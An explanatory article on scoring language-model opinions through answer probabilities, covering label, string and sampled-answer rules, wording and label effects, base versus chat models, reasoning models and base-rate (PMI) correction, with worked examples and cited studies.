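# Measuring stable opinions in language models with likelihood scores and refined questions

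## What it means to read an opinion off a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. People ask chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on language models, about abortion, taxes and religion. To find out which views a model favors on such topics, researchers give it questions from opinion polls and compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this with 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, and compared the answers of nine models with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States.

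The method yields exact numbers, but it is less clear what they measure, because the probabilities also depend on the wording of the question, the order and labels of the options, and how common the answer words are in ordinary text.

### From next-token probabilities to the probability of an answer

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To write text, the program picks a token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the calculation. It may take the most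 probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities.

An answer often runs to several tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each calculated with the earlier parts already in place:

P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Suppose we ask a model to react to the statement "Cars should stay out of the city centre", and it gives the token "Strongly" a probability of 0.20. After "Strongly", "agree" has a probability of 0.60 and "disagree" 0.39. The answer "Strongly agree" then has a probability of 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, and "Strongly disagree" has 0.20 × 0.39 = 0.078.

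Researchers usually work with the logarithms of these numbers, partly because the probabilities of long passages are too small for standard computer arithmetic to hold. A passage of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.02, has a probability of about 10 to the power of −340, but its natural logarithm is only about −782. Logarithms also turn products into sums, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For "Strongly agree", this is −1.61 − 0.51 = −2.12. The log-odds of two opposite answers is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which equals the difference between their log-probabilities. Here it is 0.43 in favour of agreement, and a value of zero would mean that the two answers are equally likely. A "likelihood score" is the log-probability of a given answer after a given prompt, or anything computed from it. Several scoring formulas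 are in use, and they sometimes give different results.

A single answer from a language model doesn't show how probable the other options were. Repeating the question helps, but it can take many answers to reveal a less likely option. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that an option with a probability of 10 per cent has an 81 per cent chance of never appearing in five sampled answers at a common sampling setting. Reading the probabilities directly reveals such an option immediately.

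### Base models and instruction-tuned models

What the probabilities describe depends on how developers trained the model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles, code and web forum conversations continue. This produces a base model. Developers then usually post-train it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting the model so that the Assistant's replies are helpful and accurate. The result is called an instruction-tuned or chat model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes it as a model that has learned to simulate many characters and now mostly produces the lines of one.

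A base model responds to a survey question by continuing the document it appears in, and its probabilities tend to spread over several answers, as a population's answers do. An instruction-tuned model tends to put nearly all the probability on one answer. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was tuned on human feedback, typically gave more than 0.99 of the probability to a single answer. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (2025) reports that the chat version of Llama-2-7B was much further from human answers than the base version (a distance of 0.308 against 0.173) because it put high probability on a particular label such as "A".

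A value of 0.99 is not good evidence of a strong conviction, because the sharpness of a chat model's answers comes at least partly from a general tendency to settle on one output, whatever the question. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, a task that involves no opinion, and got 42 in 78 per cent of calls. They also told models to draw answers from a stated distribution and measured the gap between target and result by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released every training stage, the gap was 0.236 for the base model and rose with each stage of post-training, to 0.321, 0.411 and 0.442. Further training on ordinary text and code had no such effect on another model, Qwen2.5.

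In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, base models come closer to the distribution of human answers on questions that divide people, while instruction-tuned models come closer on questions where people mostly agree.

Chat models also decline to answer. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten of them the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. Without an added instruction to choose, four of the ten models never picked an option. Of 100 such replies the researchers read, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion. Santurkar and colleagues, who looked only at the probabilities of the option letters, had found refusal rates as low as 1 to 2 per cent in feedback-tuned models. The two studies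 used different models, but they also used different procedures, and comparing only the option letters always yields a most likely one. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) objects to survey formats because they force a choice from a model that would have put off a real user, and the researcher then records that choice as a preference.

### What the word "opinion" covers

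Social scientists have used "opinion" to mean more than a probability. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the psychologist Daniel Katz, who saw an attitude as a durable orientation toward an object and an opinion as its visible expression. The paper then adopts a definition with three elements: an object of thought, acts of constructing and evaluating that object, and an agent who performs those acts. When it applies this definition to language models, the model is the agent.

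In this literature, a language model's opinion is its tendency to favour some answers over others when asked a question. Santurkar and colleagues measure "LM opinions" as a distribution over the answer options, and Shen and colleagues define a model's "value representation" in the same way. Santurkar and colleagues add that they do not view language models as having opinions of their own, but as reflecting those of the humans involved in their design. The definition leaves open whether there is anyone to hold the opinion. It also leaves open whether the tendency concerns the issue or only the question form, meaning one particular way of putting the question, with its wording, polarity, option order, labels and answer format all fixed. A change in the answer that comes from the form alone is a question effect. The stance is the position on the issue that remains after researchers have balanced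 out or subtracted such effects.

Saying that a model has a belief is a stronger claim than saying it has an opinion. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) build a test from the philosophical view that a system has a belief if assuming so predicts its actions well enough. For each of 500 cases, such as a patient who may have chronic kidney disease, they collected 16 outputs from a model: stated probabilities, yes-or-no decisions, and bets at given odds. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the outputs, could predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outputs correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time; for weaker models, they were much less accurate. By this standard, one tilted answer to one question is no evidence of belief, because the test requires agreement across many outputs.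 Their cases also concerned matters of fact, such as whether the patient is ill. Whether capital punishment is wrong has no such outcome to check against, so their result does not carry over to opinions without further work.

A persona is a character that the prompt asks the model to play. Santurkar and colleagues measured a model's default distribution of answers, with only the question in the prompt, separately from a steered one, for instance after an instruction to pretend to be a Democrat. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models speak as historical figures such as Darwin and used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. Prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on the probe results. Even training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model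 on 300 in-character answers per figure moved the period's false beliefs only 0.05 of the way from the "false" region to the "true" one. As Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge, the probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

The default distribution also reflects a persona. If Marks and colleagues are right, an unsteered chat model answers as the Assistant. They think it makes more sense to attribute beliefs to that character than to the underlying model, though they are unsure how complete their account is. Researchers can use a likelihood score without settling which of the two holds the beliefs, provided they report the prompt that produced it.

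Researchers can also ask a model how other people would answer. A model that estimates that 60 per cent of Americans favour a policy is making a forecast without taking a side. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three models for the views of particular national groups in two ways, by reading the probabilities of the option letters and by having the model write a percentage for each option. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37 per cent of questions from the World Values Survey. Liu and colleagues call the letter probabilities "behaviour" and the written percentages "knowledge", but "behaviour" fits only when the model would begin its reply with an option letter, which chat models often do not.

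Post-training tends to make models worse at simulating survey participants but better at predicting survey results. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 Pew questions about the economy. The base models came closer to the human distribution in all three pairs when answering as individual participants, but the post-trained versions were generally better at predicting the percentages directly. With the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for example, post-training raised the average error of the simulated answers from 0.274 to 0.427 and lowered that of the predictions from 0.223 to 0.185. A chat model can therefore predict public opinion well even when its own answers differ greatly from it.

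### Stability and validity

Even with the definition settled, the tendency can be hard to measure. Röttger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the proposition that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral". GPT-3.5 agreed when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" on the proposition and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Few English speakers would see any difference between the two requests. Contradictions of this kind appeared on 23 of the 62 propositions. Someone who had used only one of the wordings would have reported a clear opinion without learning that the other wording reversed it.

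Answers are stable when they agree across different forms of the same question, and GPT-3.5's answers here were not. But stability alone doesn't make a score informative. Shen and colleagues imagine a scoring method that assigns equal probability to every option, for every question and every phrasing. Its scores would be perfectly stable but would carry no information about the model.

It lacks validity. A score is valid when it measures what researchers take it to measure, and validity is always relative to a use. The letter probabilities may accurately record how a model responds to one multiple-choice form but poorly predict the advice it gives in conversation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, apply the same idea to models that stand in for human respondents. They count a model's answers as valid for a given purpose when a researcher can draw the same conclusions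 from them as from people's answers. They tested fourteen "decision models", a new kind of commercial model that returns a probability for each point of a rating scale and writes no text. Each model received the profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and a 68-item workplace questionnaire. Every model's probabilities predicted the employees' answers less accurately than the plain answer frequencies of other respondents did.

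Answers about opinions are harder to check than answers about facts. Researchers can compare what someone reports as their hourly pay with payroll records, but Kalton and Schuman (1982) observe in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that opinion questions have no true value to look up. Researchers can only test whether the answers relate to other things as theory predicts, and if they don't, either the theory or the question may be at fault. For a language model, the natural comparison is with what it writes and does outside the survey.

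### The same difficulty in surveys of people

Kalton and Schuman were writing about human respondents, and the problem was already old. In *Forbid Or Allow?*, Frankovic recounts an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941. Half of his American sample was asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Seventy-five per cent would not allow such speeches, but only 54 per cent would forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and reported it, along with many others, in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. In one of these others, which Kalton and Schuman summarise, 59.6 per cent of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. When the statement instead said that social conditions are more to blame than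 individuals, only 43.2 per cent disagreed, although both figures should measure the same opinion.

People also answer survey questions when they have no opinion. When Schuman and Presser asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, 30 per cent gave a view; an explicit "no opinion" option cut the share to 10 per cent or less. This closely resembles what chat models do when forced to choose an answer. However, Frankovic notes that wording rarely changes results by ten percentage points or more, and that in 1989 nearly equal shares of Americans would "forbid" (34 per cent) and "not allow" (35 per cent) a speech by an admitted communist.

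The psychologists Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski later proposed an account of where such effects arise in *Cognitive processes underlying context effects in attitude measurement*. They divided the process of answering an attitude question into four stages: the respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgement from them and selects a response. Earlier questions can affect every stage. *The psychology of survey response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) extended this into a general theory of how people answer surveys. The theory concerns human memory, and there is no reason to assume that a language model goes through the same stages. Its distinction between judgement and response is still useful, because a response can change when a judgement has to fit one of the options on offer, even if the judgement itself stays the same.

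Kalton and Schuman report that experienced survey analysts distrust the bare percentages from any single opinion question and prefer to compare groups who answered the same form, hoping that the question effect cancels out. It often does, but not always. To study the effect itself, survey researchers had to give each wording to a different random half of the sample, because a person who has just heard one version will remember it when asked the other. But a researcher can ask the same language model both versions, each in a fresh session that retains nothing of the other. Two question forms that pose the same decision and differ in one factor, as "allow" and "forbid" were meant to do, make a flip pair. With a model, a researcher can measure the difference between the two answers for each question.

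## Scoring answers by the probability a model gives them

To measure the difference between two forms of a question, a researcher first has to turn the model's probabilities into a score for each answer. Some scoring rules use only the probability of the letter in front of an option, while others use the probability of the option's full text or of a whole written reply. Many studies count sampled answers instead of using probabilities. For the same model, two rules can give different answers the highest score, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

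### Option labels

Santurkar and colleagues score the option label. They collected the Pew questions in a dataset called OpinionQA, and they give the model each question with a letter in front of each option. The researcher reads the log-probability (lp) of each letter as the next token, ignores every other token and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

D(A) = e^lp(A) / (e^lp(A) + e^lp(B) + e^lp(C) + …)

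Suppose the labels A, B and C have log-probabilities of −1.2, −1.6 and −3.0. Their probabilities are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to 0.55. Dividing each by this total gives 0.54, 0.37 and 0.09.

Pew also records refusals for most questions, so "Refused" appears in the prompt as another lettered option. Santurkar and colleagues leave this option out of the distribution and compute a separate refusal probability by dividing the probability of the refusal label by the total for all labels, including refusal. If the example also had a refusal label, D, with a log-probability of −2.3 (a probability of 0.10), the refusal probability would be 0.10 / 0.65 = 0.15. The figures for A, B and C would stay the same.

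They separate refusal because they treat the other options as points on a scale, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a refusal has no place on it. To compare a model with the public, they use the 1-Wasserstein distance. This multiplies each amount of probability moved by the number of steps it moves, and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. They divide this distance by its largest possible value and subtract the result from 1 to get an alignment score. If the public split 0.34, 0.37 and 0.29 on the example question, 0.20 of the model's probability would have to move two steps, from A to C. The distance would be 0.40 out of a possible 2, and the alignment 0.80. A measure that ignored the order of the options would treat "a fair amount" and "not at all" as equally far from "a great deal".

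The rescaling discards the other 0.45 of the probability. Some of it may belong to the same letters in another form, and some to the openings of sentences, such as "I" or "As". Dividing by 0.55 amounts to assuming that these other replies would split between the options as the letters do, which can be badly wrong. If 0.40 of the discarded probability belonged to replies that begin with "I" and go on to choose B, the model would choose B with a probability of 0.60 and A with 0.30, although A has the highest label score. Rescaling leaves the log-odds of A against B at 0.4, but it removes the information about how likely the model was to answer with a letter at all. Labels with a total probability of 0.0055 could yield the same three figures.

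Santurkar and colleagues checked for this problem by adding up the probability on the options before rescaling. The total averaged at least 30 per cent and was notably higher for models tuned on human feedback. They considered this reasonable, but most of a model's probability could still lie outside the options, and the total could be much lower than average on some questions. The total is therefore worth reporting next to the distribution.

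Scoring an answer by the probability of its letter can also mislead, because tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, usually treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens. Some models, such as Bloomz, put more probability on the version with the space. Shen and colleagues found that switching between the two sets of tokens could change the most likely answer on more than half of the questions, and they took both versions into account in their own experiments.

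*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) uses words as labels. It asks models for a structured reply with a "stance" field and reads the probabilities of seven stance labels at the point where the field's value begins. Labels that start with the same token, as "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" would, have the same probability at that point, so distinguishing them takes an extra step. The study then computes the entropy of the seven probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, from 0 (all on one label) to 1 (all equal). The entropy never fell much below 0.35, even when a model had fully committed to one stance. This is about the entropy of a distribution with 0.85 on one label and 0.025 on each of the others. The study attributes this floor to how the labels break into tokens, so an entropy of 0.35 in this set-up does not indicate doubt.

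### Yes against no, for against against

When a question has two opposite answers, the log-odds puts the result into one number with a sign. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models follow stories rather than of opinions, shows the simplest version: it subtracts the log-probability of one location, such as "basket", from that of another, such as "box". For opinions the two words are usually "yes" and "no", which a model can write in several ways. The score should cover all of them:

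log-odds = log [ (P("Yes") + P("yes") + P("YES") + …) / (P("No") + P("no") + P("NO") + …) ]

The sums should also include versions with a leading space. The researcher has to add the probabilities before taking the logarithm, because adding log-probabilities would multiply the probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "No" 0.32. The log-odds from these spellings alone is −0.06, a slight lean towards no. If the other spellings of "yes" add 0.10 and those of "no" only 0.02, the totals are 0.40 and 0.34, and the log-odds becomes +0.16.

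Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used the words "for" and "against". They gave models 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, and told them to vote with one of the two words. From the probabilities of the two tokens, P+ and P−, they computed

P_norm = max(P+, P−) / (P+ + P−)

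This number runs from 0.5, when the two votes are equally likely, to 1. It measures how certain the model is but not which vote it favors, so a value of 0.95 can mean a log-odds of either +2.9 or −2.9. To find the direction, Chen and colleagues compared the models' votes with those of the parties. The models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-conservative ones. In the Spanish test the models could also abstain, but the formula has no term for abstention.

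GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini had certainty scores close to 1 in all three countries. Llama 3-8B was moderately certain, while the scores of Llama 2-7B, Falcon3-7B, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B were more spread out. Chen and colleagues interpret the GPT models' high scores as a sign of strong and stable ideological commitment. The scores alone are not enough to show this, because GPT-4o also settles on one answer when asked for a random number, where no ideology is involved.

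Other researchers record only which answer is more probable, not by how much. Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024), in *CIVICS*, tested base models on 699 statements, collected in five languages, about topics such as immigration and disability rights. They wrote six prompts for each statement. Three asked whether it was true or accurate or whether the model agreed with it, and three asked the reverse, for instance whether it was false. They compared the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after each prompt, took a majority vote across the six, and recorded "neutral" when neither side had a majority. "Neutral" was the most common result, followed by "agree".

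This rule also labels a model "neutral" if it favours "Yes" after all six prompts, because its three answers to the reversed prompts count as disagreement. The vote cannot distinguish a model with no lean on the issue from one that leans heavily towards the word "yes". It also gives a log-odds of 0.01 the same weight as one of 5. Averaging the log-odds over the prompts, after flipping the sign for the reversed ones, would take their size into account.

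### Answer strings and whole replies

Instead of a label, a researcher can score the text of the answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Each additional token lowers the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. To compensate, many researchers divide the sum by the number of tokens:

mean log-probability = (1/n) × [log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(token n)]

Perplexity is e to the power of minus the mean log probability of the tokens, so it contains the same information as that mean. More predictable text has a lower perplexity. One divided by the perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

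Which answer scores highest can depend on whether we use the sum or the mean. The first two rows of this table extend the example of the statement about cars in the city centre, in which "Strongly agree" had a probability of 0.20 × 0.60. The last two rows show invented replies of 10 and 20 tokens.

| Answer | Tokens | Sum of log-probabilities | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Agree" | 1 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
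| "Strongly agree" | 2 | −2.12 | −1.06 |
| Short reply | 10 | −15 | −1.5 |
| Long reply | 20 | −24 | −1.2 |

The sum ranks "Agree" above "Strongly agree" and the short reply above the long one, and the mean reverses both rankings. "Strongly agree" does better on the mean because "agree" is easy to predict after "Strongly". By the sum, the model is about 8,000 times as likely to write the exact short reply as the exact long one.

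The sum gives the true probability of the exact text but favours short answers, while the mean can overcorrect for length. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compared the two on a grammar test in which the model chose between a singular and a plural verb. When the singular form took two tokens and the plural only one, the mean favoured the singular at every point after early training, whichever form was correct. The paper concludes that dividing by the number of tokens is too strong a correction. Writing answers of equal length avoids the problem. Even then, an answer made of common words can score highest because it is likely after any question, and removing that advantage takes a separate base-rate correction.

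Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) scored whole replies in the same way in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They wrote 96 everyday situations with six possible replies each, every reply expressing one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable. The model did not write a reply. Instead, the researchers counted the reply with the highest mean log-probability as its choice. The replies to each situation were similar in length, which limits the effect of dividing by length. The researchers then trained ten models on short reactions written from one of the beliefs. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, the share of situations in which a model chose the reply for that belief rose from 16.7 per cent to between 31 and 41 per cent.

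A reply's score applies only to its exact wording, and people can express the same belief in many other ways, so using one reply to represent a belief requires evidence that it does. Wu and colleagues asked nine clinically trained raters to match the replies to the beliefs. The raters chose the intended belief for 79.5 per cent of the replies, compared with 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. Before training, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) changed which belief ranked first in six of the ten models.

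### Counting sampled answers

The alternative to reading probabilities is to sample N answers from the model and estimate each option's probability as n/N, where n is the number of times the model chose it. For an option with a true probability of one half, this estimate is typically off by about 0.05 with 100 samples and about 0.16 with 10.

The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that divides the logits before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Values below 1 make likely answers more likely. At a temperature of 0.7, an option that has 10 per cent of the probability against a single rival drops to about 4 per cent. Its chance of never appearing in five samples is then 81 per cent, the figure Shen and colleagues mention. At a temperature of 1, the chance would be 59 per cent. Two studies that sample the same model at different temperatures therefore estimate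 different distributions.

Sampling takes more computation than reading label probabilities, which requires a single calculation for all the options. Scoring full strings requires one calculation per option, still far fewer than a hundred samples. But sampled replies are closer to what a user would see, and they include refusals, hedges and other responses that label scores leave out. Someone has to decide which option each reply chose. When Shen and colleagues found no valid option in a reply, they credited an equal fraction to every option, which pulls the estimate towards an even split.

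Many commercial models can only be sampled, because the provider returns no log-probabilities. Other providers return them only for the most likely tokens. At the time of OpinionQA, OpenAI returned them for at most 100 tokens and AI21 Labs for at most 10, so an option label could be missing from the list. Santurkar and colleagues then gave the missing label the largest probability it could have had, which is the smaller of the lowest listed probability and the total unlisted probability. If the listed probabilities add up to 0.97 and the lowest is 0.002, the missing label gets 0.002. This works well for rare options, but it can't rank them when two are missing. Some researchers, such as Shen and colleagues, avoid the problem by studying only models with downloadable weights. Asking a model to write down percentages is not a substitute, because the written figures often don't match its answers.

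Counting the answers a model generates is more common than scoring them by probability. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that gave surveys to language models. Five used the logits, seven sampled a single answer, three used greedy decoding, and only four took 100 samples.

### How much the rule matters

The scoring rule can change a model's results on multiple-choice tests. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on irony, metaphor and other indirect language, and scored the options by label, by string, by free generation and by rating. For a rating, the model judged each option on a five-point scale, and the score was the average of the points weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. If the points 1 to 5 have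 probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, the score is 3.7.

Label scoring did best for three of the four models and free generation for the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. For text-davinci-002, the best method varied with the kind of indirect language. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that researchers can therefore choose, even unintentionally, the method that gives the result they expect. They could judge the methods against correct answers, which an opinion survey doesn't have.

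Shen and colleagues made the comparison for opinions, using 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll about topics such as family, religion and politics. They tested instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Falcon and Bloomz families, as well as some base models, and scored every question in three ways:

- The token score is the probability of the option label, rescaled over the labels.
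- The sequence score uses the full option, such as "A. Strongly agree". It takes one divided by the perplexity of each option and rescales the results to add up to one.
- The text score is the share of ten sampled replies, at a temperature of 1, that chose the option.

They then changed the form of the question without changing its meaning. One prompt asked for a letter, another started the model's reply with "Certainly! I would select option", and another included a solved example about which animal lives in water. They also reversed the order of the labels, so that "Very important" had the letter D instead of A, and replaced the letters with numbers. For each change they measured how often the top answer switched (the mismatch rate) and how far the whole distribution moved (the Jensen-Shannon distance). The distance also detects shifts that leave the top answer in place, such as from 0.9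 against 0.1 to 0.6 against 0.4.

All three scores changed considerably when the prompt or the labels changed, but the sequence score was the most stable on average in both cases. Across prompts, its distributions moved least in every model, and its top answer switched less often in Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral. The text score was not reliably more stable than the token score across prompts, contrary to what earlier work had suggested, but it was more stable across labels in the Llama and Qwen models. Larger models were more stable with all three scores. Averaging over the prompts did not remove the effect of the labels.

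Part of the sequence score's advantage comes from the way it is calculated. After the letter "A", the rest of "A. Strongly agree" is almost certain, because the model only has to copy it from the prompt. Suppose that A has a probability of 0.90 and B 0.10, and that each letter is followed by three tokens with a probability close to 1. The fourth roots of the two probabilities are 0.97 and 0.56, which rescale to scores of 0.63 and 0.37. These scores are closer to an even split, and two distributions that are both near an even split cannot be far apart. This would lower the Jensen-Shannon distance even if the model were just as unstable as before. But it would not change which option ranks first, so it does not explain the lower mismatch rates.

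To see whether the scores carry information, Shen and colleagues also added one of six countries, including Mexico, Egypt and Germany, to the prompt and checked whether the answers came closer to those of people who live there. The answers did under all three rules, except for the text score of Llama-3.2-3B. The token score improved most for the majority of models. For several others, including Llama-3.1-70B, the text score changed much less, so adding the country changed the probabilities more than the written answers.

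Shen and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' judgements about actions. GPT-4-turbo wrote ten short scenarios for each question, each with two actions that reflect opposite values. In one, a spouse suggests taking in their elderly parents, and the main character either prepares a room or proposes a nearby care home. The models rated how much they favoured each action, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the models' survey scores. Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3. The text score reached about 0.4 for two Qwen models, while smaller models often showed no significant correlation or a negative one. The researchers conclude that the sequence score is the most robust of the three, but that none gives much insight into what a model prefers in concrete situations. The ratings are also answers to questions, so even a high correlation would not have shown how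 the models behave.

### Models that reason before they answer

All the rules that read probabilities assume that the answer comes directly after the question. Many chat models now write a reasoning text first, and the probability of the answer then depends on what that text contains. A model of this kind has no single answer probability that a researcher could read off. It has to be averaged over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write, each weighted by its own probability:

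P(answer | question) = sum over all r of P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

Nobody can list all these texts, so researchers estimate the sum from a sample. If a model writes three reasoning texts, and the probability of "agree" after each is 0.99, 0.98 and 0.04, the estimate is the average, 0.67. Using only one of the texts would have suggested that the model was almost certain to agree or almost certain not to. Researchers can also sample many complete replies and count the final answers, which estimates the same quantity with somewhat more noise. Forcing the model to answer immediately gives a single probability, but only for answers given without reasoning.

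Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, tested how reasoning affects repeated answers. They asked ten models questions on 20 topics, from free speech to surrogacy, and told them to answer directly, to reason first, or to review their reasoning and reconsider. Each model answered every question five times at its default settings. The researchers scored the answers from −1 to 1 and defined reliability as 1 minus half the average difference between pairs of answers. For example, four answers of "agree" (0.5) and one of "disagree" (−0.5) give a reliability of 0.80.

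Reasoning lowered reliability in nine of the ten models, but only by 0.01 to 0.04. GPT-4o went from 0.92 to 0.90 and Llama 3.3 70B from 0.99 to 0.96. Reconsidering lowered it further in most cases, down to 0.82 for Llama 3.2 3B. Refusals and invalid answers did not rise consistently, so Kour and colleagues suspect that different reasoning texts lead to different answers, or that reasoning brings out conflicting considerations. They repeated each question in the same words, so their results show how much a single reply can mislead but don't measure stability across question forms.

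Reasoning also changed how strong the opinions appeared. On a scale from 0 (always neutral or refusing) to 1 (always at an extreme), GPT-4o's score rose from 0.45 to 0.64 and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 0.36 to 0.54, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.79 to 0.69. Scores from direct answers therefore cannot replace scores from a model that reasons, and no fixed correction would convert between them.

Libovický found larger effects when he compared four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with human answers to the World Values Survey. He used 143 questions in English, German and Czech, and varied whether the model gave only a number or reasoned first, and whether he used greedy decoding or sampling. He then measured the mean squared difference between the model's average answers and those of a country's population, with all scales converted to run from 0 to 1. The same difference between two countries'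 populations ranged from 0.009 (the United States and Britain) to 0.069 (Germany and Iran).

With reasoning, the Mistral model differed from the American public by 0.022 when answers were sampled and by 0.188 under greedy decoding. The first difference is about as large as that between two Western countries, and the second is far larger than that between any two of the countries. Greedy decoding produces only one reasoning text, and so only one term of the sum, which may not be typical. Sampling brought the averages closer to the American ones for all four models, with and without reasoning. Reasoning had a less consistent effect. Among sampled answers, it reduced the difference for three models but increased it for EuroLLM, from 0.059 to 0.125.

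The averages settled after about 100 samples, but comparing whole distributions by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is sensitive to rare answers, took several hundred. Most of the studies Libovický lists used between one and ten samples.

Libovický recommends reasoning with at least 100 samples, partly because it resembles ordinary use and partly because it tends to bring models closer to human answers. The first reason is stronger for anyone who wants to know a model's own opinions, which may differ from the public's. A model can also match people's average answers without matching how their answers to different questions are related. Libovický calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related, across survey respondents for human populations and across sampled sessions for models, and measured the distances between the resulting patterns. Human populations were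 0.64 to 0.95 apart. The Mistral set-up that came so close to the American averages was 1.62 away from the American pattern, because its answers to different questions were tied together much more rigidly than people's are.

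## Correcting for answers that are likely under any question

An answer can score high simply because it is likely after almost any question. To find out how much the question contributes, researchers score each answer without the question and subtract that from its score with the question.

### Common words and competing wordings

Words that are common in the training text tend to be likely answers whatever the question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 sort short texts into 14 topics. Each topic was the right answer equally often, but GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to choose a topic more often when the topic's name was more common in ordinary text (a correlation of 0.67).

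An answer can also lose probability to other wordings of itself. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a question that asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options coffee cup, whirlpool bath, cup and puddle. People pick the whirlpool bath because they choose among the four options. A language model spreads its probability over every possible text, so much of it goes to "Bathtub", which is not an option, and little goes to the rarer phrase "Whirlpool bath". Similarly, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

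An opinion can also be worded in many ways. Suppose a model asked about a policy answers "Yes" with probability 0.20, "Definitely" with 0.15, "I support it" with 0.10 and "No" with 0.30. The supporting answers add up to 0.45, but "No" is the most probable single answer. A researcher can add up the probabilities of the wordings that come to mind, as with the different spellings of "yes", but nobody can list every paraphrase.

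### Subtracting the base rate

The usual correction starts from an identity. If we multiply and divide the probability of an answer by its base rate, P(answer), and take logarithms, we get

log P(answer | question) = log P(answer) + PMI(answer, question)

PMI(answer, question) = log [ P(answer | question) / P(answer) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive when the question makes the answer more likely, negative when it makes the answer less likely, and zero when it makes no difference. By Bayes' rule, PMI also equals log [ P(question | answer) / P(question) ], so it also measures how much the answer changes the question's probability.

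P(answer) is hard to measure. With no context, the probability of "Yes" reflects how often documents begin with that word, which has little to do with how often people answer "yes". Holtzman and colleagues found that such unconditional estimates varied wildly, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not trained to assign probabilities to isolated excerpts and because many answers are extremely rare on the web.

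They therefore measured the base rate after a short neutral prompt that calls for the same kind of answer but leaves out the content of the question. This gives the domain-conditional version:

PMI_DC = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral prompt)

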